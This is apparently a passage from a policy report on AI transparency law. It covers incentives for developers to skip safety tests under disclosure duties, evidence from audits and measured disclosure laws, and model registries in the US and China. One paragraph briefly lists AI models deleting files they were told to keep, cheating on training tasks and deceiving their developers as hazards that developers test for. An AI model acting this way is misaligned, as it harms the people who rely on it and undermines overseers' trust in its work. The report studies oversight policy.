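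Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, trace Shavell's result for sellers to his assumption that buyer and seller are equally well informed before anyone investigates. They give the example of a homeowner who suspects water under her foundations. If she has to disclose a surveyor's report, she may decide not to hire a surveyor, because buyers who know nothing will value her house like any other. Owners of sound houses, by contrast, may pay for surveys whose only use is to distinguish their houses from the rest. A developer whose staff have already noticed something worrying in a model is in the first homeowner's position, so under a duty to disclose, developers are most likely to skip tests on the models that most need them.

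Even so, mandatory disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller who finds water stays silent, and the buyer never learns that the house needs repairs. Voluntary disclosure can do better under different assumptions, for example if the seller can make repairs before the sale.

### The argument in steps, with an example

For a disclosure law to keep safety-critical information from existing, all of the following have to be true:

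1. The developer doesn't know whether its model has a certain hazard, and finding out takes a deliberate test.
2. Nothing forces it to run that test.
3. It expects that it would have to disclose a bad result, because someone might discover that it knew.
4. Disclosing a bad result would cost it more than having no result, for example through a delayed release, lost customers or a lawsuit.
5. That cost, multiplied by the chance of a bad result, is greater than everything it would gain from testing.
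6. It would have run the test if there had been no duty to disclose.

Even if all six are true, a developer's failure to test leaves people outside the company worse off only if the developer would have acted on a bad result by fixing the model, restricting it or warning someone. If it would have kept the result secret and released the model anyway, they lose little.

Suppose a test costs a developer 1. It has a 0.8 probability of showing that the model is safe, which is worth 3, and a 0.2 probability of revealing a hazard, which would cost the developer 20 to disclose publicly. Not testing is worth 0.

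| What happens to a bad result | Cost to the developer | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must publish it | 20 | 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6 |
| The developer must report it through a confidential channel | 5 | 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4 |
| The developer may keep it private | 0 | 2.4 − 0 − 1 = 1.4 |

The developer tests if it may keep a bad result private, but not if it must publish it. It tests whenever it would lose less than 7 from disclosure. A confidential channel that cuts this loss from 20 to 5 therefore leads the developer to test again and, unlike a right to silence, also informs someone outside the company of the hazard.

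Whether testing is worthwhile also depends on how likely the developer thinks a hazard is. If it puts the chance at 5%, testing is worth 0.85 even when it must publish a bad result. Above about 9%, testing is no longer worthwhile. A developer with these payoffs would test the models it was confident were safe and not the ones it suspected were hazardous, much like Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowners.

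The example assumes that nobody thinks worse of a model because the developer hasn't tested it. If the developer stood to lose more than 2.6 from suspicion of an untested model, it would test the model even if it had to publish the results. That would bring back something like unraveling, but outsiders can only be suspicious of a missing test if they know that a careful developer would have run it.

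### Evidence from environmental audits

The most useful data on whether companies avoid learning things that could hurt them come from American environmental law. Large firms often have to audit themselves to find out whether they are breaking the rules. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes a Texas operation that had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks. But in several well-publicized cases, including that of the brewer Coors, companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, reported them to regulators, and received significant fines.

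In response, more than 20 states passed laws to protect firms that audited themselves. "Privilege" laws kept audit findings out of court and away from the public or regulators, while "immunity" laws spared firms penalties for violations they found and disclosed. If fear of disclosure had been discouraging audits, these laws should have led to more of them.

A survey of 988 manufacturing facilities found no such effect. The National Conference of State Legislatures carried it out, and Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*, summarize the results:

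| State's approach | Facilities conducting audits | Same, four years earlier | Auditing facilities that had disclosed a violation found in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law protecting audits | 78% | 74% | 28% |
| Policy of leniency, but no law | 82% | 76% | 29% |
| Neither | 80% | 73% | 29% |

The differences in auditing rates were not statistically significant. Stoner and Miller worked for the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws and paid for the study, although it didn't write the questions or conduct the interviews. Only 41% of the facilities approached took part. It is also hard to tell from the results how thoroughly each facility looked for problems, since one that checks its paperwork and one that samples its chimneys both count as conducting audits.

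Some facilities still did not audit because they feared that an agency might obtain the report and use it against them. This was the second most important reason for not auditing, after having few problems complying. Among facilities that did audit, 90% said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors did was a very important reason for doing so.

Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, used data on S&P 500 firms and also found that the protective laws had no statistically significant effect on self-auditing. Facilities were more likely to audit if their firms had faced past inspections or a greater threat of liability for contaminated sites. By contrast, Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege laws tended to reduce toxic pollution, which they attribute to more self-auditing.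 They also found that sweeping immunity increased pollution by weakening firms' incentives to prevent it.

These studies suggest that fear of disclosure has a modest effect on whether firms investigate, and that the chance of an inspection matters more. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a factory audit checks for known kinds of violation at a fairly predictable cost. A developer that found a catastrophic ability in a nearly finished model could lose far more than a manufacturer that found a leaking valve.

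Leniency may also attract mainly minor disclosures. Since 1995, the EPA has reduced fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that failures of reporting or record-keeping made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under this policy, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through its normal enforcement. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Some of the difference arises because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. But fines before any reduction were also lower for self-reported violations. The EPA had cited the number of disclosures as evidence of the policy's success.

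### Evidence from technology companies

The closest case in the technology industry is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Four current and former employees later gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had suppressed research on child safety. According to their account, made public in September 2025, Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics weeks after the leak. They said it suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings in vaguer terms. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

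These allegations are disputed, although they come from people who worked there. The company had reason to fear another leak or a lawsuit rather than a new disclosure law, but the incentive is similar. The alleged response was also less drastic than giving up research, because a vaguely worded study still exists, though it is less useful to anyone who later reads it.

For AI developers, there is better evidence that they keep some safety research private than that they avoid doing it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay from 2025, collects accounts from current and former staff:

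- **OpenAI.** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing research that drew attention to the risk of human extinction. Leo Gao, a current researcher at the time, said that most of the company's research relevant to that risk did come out.
- **Google DeepMind.** The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.
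- **Anthropic.** A staff member said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything.

The essay states confidently that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves, but its explanations are much more tentative. It suggests that developers may want to be "the only safe lab" or to get ahead of rivals before regulation tightens. It also gives innocent explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the danger of helping people misuse models, and says these probably account for most of the unpublished work. All of these accounts are evidence that developers withhold research they have already done. None describes a developer dropping a safety test because it would have had to disclose the result.

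A gap in what companies publish is not necessarily evidence of strategic ignorance. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicize findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. But the universities' share was only 6%, even though they don't sell the models. Universities lack the companies' data on how people use the models, which may explain their low share, while commercial incentives may still explain the companies' share. Researchers can't tell from paper counts alone whether these explanations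 are right, or whether a company never did the research or did it but never published it.

### How the law can respond

The simplest answer to strategic ignorance is to require developers to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that governments know enough to do so. American rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame lasting 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

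For AI, the problem is greater because new models can have abilities that nobody thought to test for when the rule was written. A developer can also comply with little effort, by running an evaluation once with simple prompts, even though a determined attacker would spend weeks trying to get dangerous output from the model. A law that lets developers design their own tests, as the state laws largely do, adapts better to new abilities but leaves developers more room to avoid tests they expect to go badly. SB 53's liability for false statements does not solve this, since a developer that never tested for a danger can truthfully say it found no evidence of it.

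Liability for harm could directly penalize developers for not knowing about a hazard. In the numerical example, suppose that an undiscovered hazard would cost the developer *L* in damages, which it could avoid by finding the hazard in time. Not testing then costs the developer 0.2*L* on average. If *L* is greater than 13, the developer is better off testing, even if it has to publish a bad result.

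Negligence law would have this effect only if courts treated the failure to investigate as careless in itself. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that takes proper care in manufacturing its product avoids liability, so negligence law leaves its reasons for testing unchanged. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Customers in the model then have no reason to care about the risk, because they know that the firm will compensate them, and a bad test result no longer reduces its sales. The assumption of full compensation fails for a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, in which the damages could exceed the developer's assets. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* likewise concludes that the choice between mandatory disclosure and liability depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability for the harm.

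Heavier penalties for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers in the model disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has stayed silent. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

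Lawmakers can also make a bad result less damaging to whoever reports it. They can limit who sees it by providing a confidential channel, as aviation does with protected safety reports. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a duty to disclose that applies only after the sale. In their model, this gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose before the sale, and still brings out bad news that sellers would hide if they were allowed to stay silent. A comparable rule for AI might let a developer fix a hazard before publishing it. Delay would be a poor choice if the AI model was already in use and people could protect themselves if they knew about the hazard.

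Leniency seems to work better when companies also expect an inspection. In 1996, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest. It offered reduced penalties to mills that audited themselves and said that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. They had corrected most of them by June 1998, and they paid no penalties. Stoner and Miller describe this as one of the EPA's successes. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the letters is uncertain, but the coming inspections gave the mills a reason other than goodwill to look for violations.

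Developers also need many safety tests for their own purposes. They want to know whether customers can bypass a model's safeguards, whether the model deletes files it was told to keep, and whether it cheats on the tasks used to train it. A developer that relies on a model to write its code has a strong reason to find out whether the model is deceiving it. In the example, these benefits have the same effect as avoided damages. If finding a hazard early saves the developer more than 13, it will test despite the duty to publish. This incentive probably protects tests of reliability and security better than tests for rare catastrophic misuse, because most of the harm from such misuse would fall on people outside the company.

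## Disclosure laws whose effects have been measured, from toxic releases to hiring algorithms

Whether a disclosure law does more good than harm depends on how firms and their customers respond, so theory alone can't settle it. Other industries have had such laws for decades, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. Three well-studied American examples concern factory emissions, restaurant hygiene and heart surgery. A fourth, New York City's law on hiring software, is among the first to apply to AI.

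All four publish a figure and rely on other people to react to it. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 such policies by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, divides this reaction into two stages. The people who receive the information have to change their decisions because of it, and firms then have to notice those changes and respond as lawmakers intended.

### Factory emissions

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required manufacturers to report every year how much they released of each of about 300 toxic chemicals. The EPA has published these reports since 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory sets no limit on releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

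In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first released the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

It is harder to say how much of the overall fall was due to disclosure. The inventory began nationwide at once, so there were no unaffected factories for comparison, and Congress tightened general air pollution rules in 1990. The figures also come from the companies, which may estimate their emissions instead of measuring them.

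*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported toxic releases with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops in the readings. It also checked the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural data sets, where about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The numbers for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit this pattern.

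Neither test proves fraud, because monitors also pick up pollution from cars and from factories too small to report, and rough estimates can distort the pattern of digits. But the study shows that part of the celebrated fall may have occurred only in the companies' reports. Researchers could discover this because the government had a second source of data that the companies didn't control.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

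In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection near the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) became the standard evidence that disclosure can improve health. It found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

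Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned the last finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, which repeated the analysis with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

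Higher scores are weak evidence that restaurants became cleaner, because inspectors can become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), an earlier study, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, though, and the reanalysis doesn't show that grades are useless.

### Heart surgery report cards

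New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, in the early 1990s, and Pennsylvania soon followed. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, an apparent success.

Such a fall may occur because surgeons operate better or because they avoid patients who are likely to die. The adjustment is meant to prevent this avoidance, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the state's data leave out. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

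Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) addressed this problem in *Is More Information Better?* They used national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states. They followed patients who had bypass surgery and also everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whom surgeons had not selected. If surgeons were only turning away sick patients, results would improve for surgery patients but not for heart attack patients as a whole.

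After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. More people had the operation, but most of the additional patients were less severely ill. Among heart attack patients as a whole, costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm overall, at least in the short run.

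The evidence is mixed. Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied elderly bypass patients in New York and found no sign that they were losing access to surgery. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. But that comparison covers only people who had surgery, so it leaves out any harm to patients whom surgeons turned away.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

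New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer in the city that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in an audit is the "impact ratio", which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain with an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this threshold is only a rule of thumb.

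The law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the results. The law instead relies on applicants avoiding biased tools and on employers fearing bad publicity or a lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether job applicants could find the required audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

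The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

**Why a missing audit is impossible to interpret.** These numbers look like evidence of mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues explain why they are not. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgment. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it uses the software. An employer for which searchers found nothing may be in any of these positions:

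- It doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit but thinks publishing it is too risky.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of the missing audits are violations and others are legal. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that break the law, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If it covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. A follow-up survey did not establish the number, though 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them.

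An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to break the disclosure law. New York State increased the risk of a lawsuit in December 2025, when it amended its human rights law to make explicit that a practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even if that effect was unintended.

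Some evidence suggests that employers do reason this way. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. In the auditors' experience, many and perhaps most tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low.

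Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organizations, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single ratio below 0.8 puts an audit in the 53%. Still, some employers evidently do publish unflattering figures, so selective publication can't fully explain why there are so few audits.

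A published audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. Auditors may also use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator.

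Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants were the majority. Such gaps can change the results substantially. Suppose a tool advances 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.8. Now suppose another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group. If the tool had rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

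Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider this unlikely, and under a milder assumption the share was 28%. Both figures are well above what a reader of the published ratios would expect.

Employers are also difficult to follow over time, because the city keeps no central collection of audits and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though an employer can't legally use a tool more than a year after its last audit. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, so here too outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit means that an employer broke the law.

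In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few and had not checked whether its system was catching them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

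The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had picked these companies from lists of employers whose audits Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found, so its review could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

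Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a firm that conducts the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department therefore had very little evidence for its view that violations were not widespread.

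WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the department's plans for 71 more positions and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, as well as a policy statement on harmful uses of algorithms. The department may now have the capacity to make the proactive checks it refused to promise in 2025.

None of this research can show whether hiring became fairer, but the law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools removes any bias in the software, but the people who screen applicants instead may be more biased, and no law requires employers to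 audit human screeners.

Connecticut has since drawn on Local Law 144 for its own rules, which apply from October 2027. They require employers to give applicants and employees written notice about such tools but don't require bias audits.

### Why the laws had different effects

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps that can keep a disclosure law from achieving its goal. The paper covers the data used to train AI models, but the gaps fit the older cases too. Daniel Ho, a co-author, also led the reanalysis of the restaurant grades.

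A *specification gap* exists when a law requires disclosure of the wrong facts. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data include personal information. To find out whether a developer used their own information, people would need a way to search the data. Local Law 144 has the same defect when it allows an employer to rely on an audit of other employers' applicants. The surgery figures came closer to what patients wanted to know, but they covered only patients who had the operation, so they left out the people the law harmed.

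The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone makes firms do. Shen and colleagues point out that regulators have policed food labels poorly, though supporters of AI transparency often cite the labels as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. The restaurant grades have less of this problem because public inspectors produce them, although the inspectors can be lenient.

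Even accurate information may not lead to the change lawmakers wanted, a problem Shen and colleagues call the *outcome gap*. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people don't read disclosures, can't understand them and wouldn't use them well if they did, and that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and popular rather than because it works. Findings on Local Law 144 support their argument. Trained students often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the audits they did find explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

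The Toxics Release Inventory is a partial counterexample to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument against mandatory disclosure. Few people who lived near a factory read its emissions report, but investors and journalists did, and companies cared what they thought. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing AI disclosures for experts who can interpret them for everyone else.

People and firms may also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Surgeons could improve their figures by refusing the patients who most needed surgery, and employers could avoid an audit by deciding that the law did not cover their software. When US law began to require allergen labels to include sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from overstating its presence than from missing it. People with sesame allergies then had fewer products to choose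 from.

The restaurant grades met more of the conditions for success than any of the other disclosures. They were simple and visible when diners were choosing where to eat, and a diner who disliked a C could often eat next door. Yet researchers still can't find a reliable effect on illness, which suggests that it is difficult to improve outcomes by giving people good information, or at least to prove that it worked.

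### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI meets the condition of having expert readers better than it meets the others. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and researchers, journalists and rival developers read what they publish. Frontier developers also depend on investors and care about their reputations, as the manufacturers did. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for disclosures to job applicants or home buyers.

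The state laws also leave less doubt than Local Law 144 about who is covered, because they use computing power and revenue, which don't depend on how a company describes its own decisions. If a large developer known to exceed both thresholds publishes no safety framework, outsiders can reasonably call that a violation. But if a developer reports no critical safety incident, they can't tell whether none occurred, the developer missed one, or it decided that an event did not meet the definition. This is another case of null compliance, which a regulator can resolve only by looking inside the company.

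Independent measurement is harder still for AI models. De Marchi and Hamilton could check companies' emissions reports against government air monitors. Outside researchers can similarly test a company's claims about a model after its release, but not its claims about a model it uses only internally.

The market pressure that disclosure usually relies on is also weak. Graham, a co-author of *Full Disclosure*, warns in the AI essay *Disclosure Dilemmas* that consumers may have no real choice, or no time or interest to switch to a safer product. Shen and colleagues add that switching achieves nothing if every supplier does the same. Few users of frontier AI are likely to change supplier because of catastrophic risk, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Governments have more reason to care, both as customers and as regulators.

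A transparency law's effect on rare outcomes is nearly impossible to measure. Even for food poisoning, which puts people in hospital every day, researchers misjudged the effect of restaurant hygiene grades for 16 years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% a year and a transparency law halved it, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with the law and 82% without it. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

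Researchers will have to study events that are more common than catastrophes, such as security breaches and failures of safeguards. These are worth studying in themselves, but they may become less frequent without any change in the risk of catastrophe, much as hygiene scores can rise without fewer people getting ill. A developer that runs harder tests may also find more problems and look less safe than a rival that runs easier ones, just as a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients can look less skilled than one who turns them away.

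Graham argues that disclosure rules can take years or decades to work, and that what matters is whether the information grows in scope, accuracy and use. Her best example is corporate financial reporting. The first US laws, from 1933 and 1934, required no standard format and left out banks and railroads. Investors found the reports useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on them, and Congress strengthened the rules after crises. AI laws could improve in the same way, and California already requires a yearly review of its main definitions. But financial crises happen often enough for lawmakers to learn what is missing, and people can recover from them, whereas a disclosure law for catastrophic risks has to become good enough before the first catastrophe.

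## Registries of models, systems and developers

Nobody could work out how many employers were breaking New York City's hiring law because nobody knew how many employers it covered. A registry can solve this problem. If every company that trains a frontier model has to register, a regulator can check which of them have published a safety framework.

A registry also gives the regulator a contact at each company, and lawmakers can attach other duties to it. They can require an update when a model changes, charge the companies for the cost of supervision, or make it illegal to operate without an entry. If the regulator can also refuse or cancel an entry, the entry works as a licence.

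Even registries with little detail in each entry can be useful when the entries are read together. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compared the Chinese and British registers and found that the entries together show which kinds of AI are spreading and which organizations build or use them. But a regulator can tell that a company is missing from a registry only if it knows from another source that the company exists, and a list of names and addresses does not show whether any company's model is dangerous.

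### American proposals and a short-lived federal duty

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. It proposed national registries for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but would not hand over the model itself. Developers that gave inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose their registration.

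The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A bank or hospital would therefore have a reason to ask a developer for proof of registration, so customers would help enforce the rule. The proposal sets no safety standard, although Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as a foundation for licensing if governments later want it.

They accept that most of those who register will mean no harm, and argue that this helps the authorities focus on those who don't register. This should work against a company that openly sells an unregistered model, because its customers or rivals can report it. It works less well against a company that keeps its model to itself, or a criminal group that has stolen one.

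*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, later set out a fuller version of the proposal. This version would require developers to register a model before deploying it publicly, so it could miss models they use only internally.

By then the United States had a reporting duty that could begin before a model was trained. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. According to *AI Model Registries*, no existing model had reached the training threshold when the proposal came out.

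In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they influenced any decision.

### China's two filing systems

China has two filing systems, and many AI products fall under both. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies file their algorithms with the central internet regulator and their generative AI services with its provincial offices. The algorithm filings began in 2022 with software that recommends content to users. The generative AI filings grew out of rules that took effect in August 2023. In practice, companies must file almost any AI service open to the Chinese public.

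By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the second kind of filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on a model already on file had completed a simpler local registration. Two months earlier, the totals were 1,112 and 731, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which adds that these are not counts of models or companies. For the algorithm filings, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations as of November 2025, and about three quarters of the organizations had only one entry.

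Anyone can see each algorithm's name, category and main purpose, along with the company, the product and a filing number. The regulator publishes this information in batches of Word documents, which readers have to download and combine to search the whole list. Services already online must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

The part of a company's filing that only the regulator sees contains technical details, a security self-assessment, monthly user numbers, and the identity documents of the employee responsible for the algorithm. For large models, it also contains the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

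Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two specialists who disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang described a system in which many companies merely had to register. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought regulators treated registration like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

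Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. They described the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the generative AI filing as much harder. Before launch, the company gives provincial officials accounts to test the model, and it may have to retrain the model several times before the officials accept it. Some of the lawyers' descriptions conflicted, and the procedures kept changing.

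Officially, no company fails the filing process in China; it adjusts its model and tries again. The government publishes only the successful filings. In May 2024, the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had been through the process. The other 55% can't all be counted as rejections or violations, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

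For public chatbots and image generators, the generative AI filing is effectively a licence. Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval", since companies can't legally launch a service without a filing number, and some app stores ask for one. The licence mostly concerns content, however. The lawyers all expected officials to focus mainly on political and other content controls, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the rules require content consistent with "core socialist values". A model that passes such a test could still help someone make a pathogen.

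It is also unclear how closely officials check what they receive. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings. Beijing has since cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter time could reflect better organization or lighter checks.

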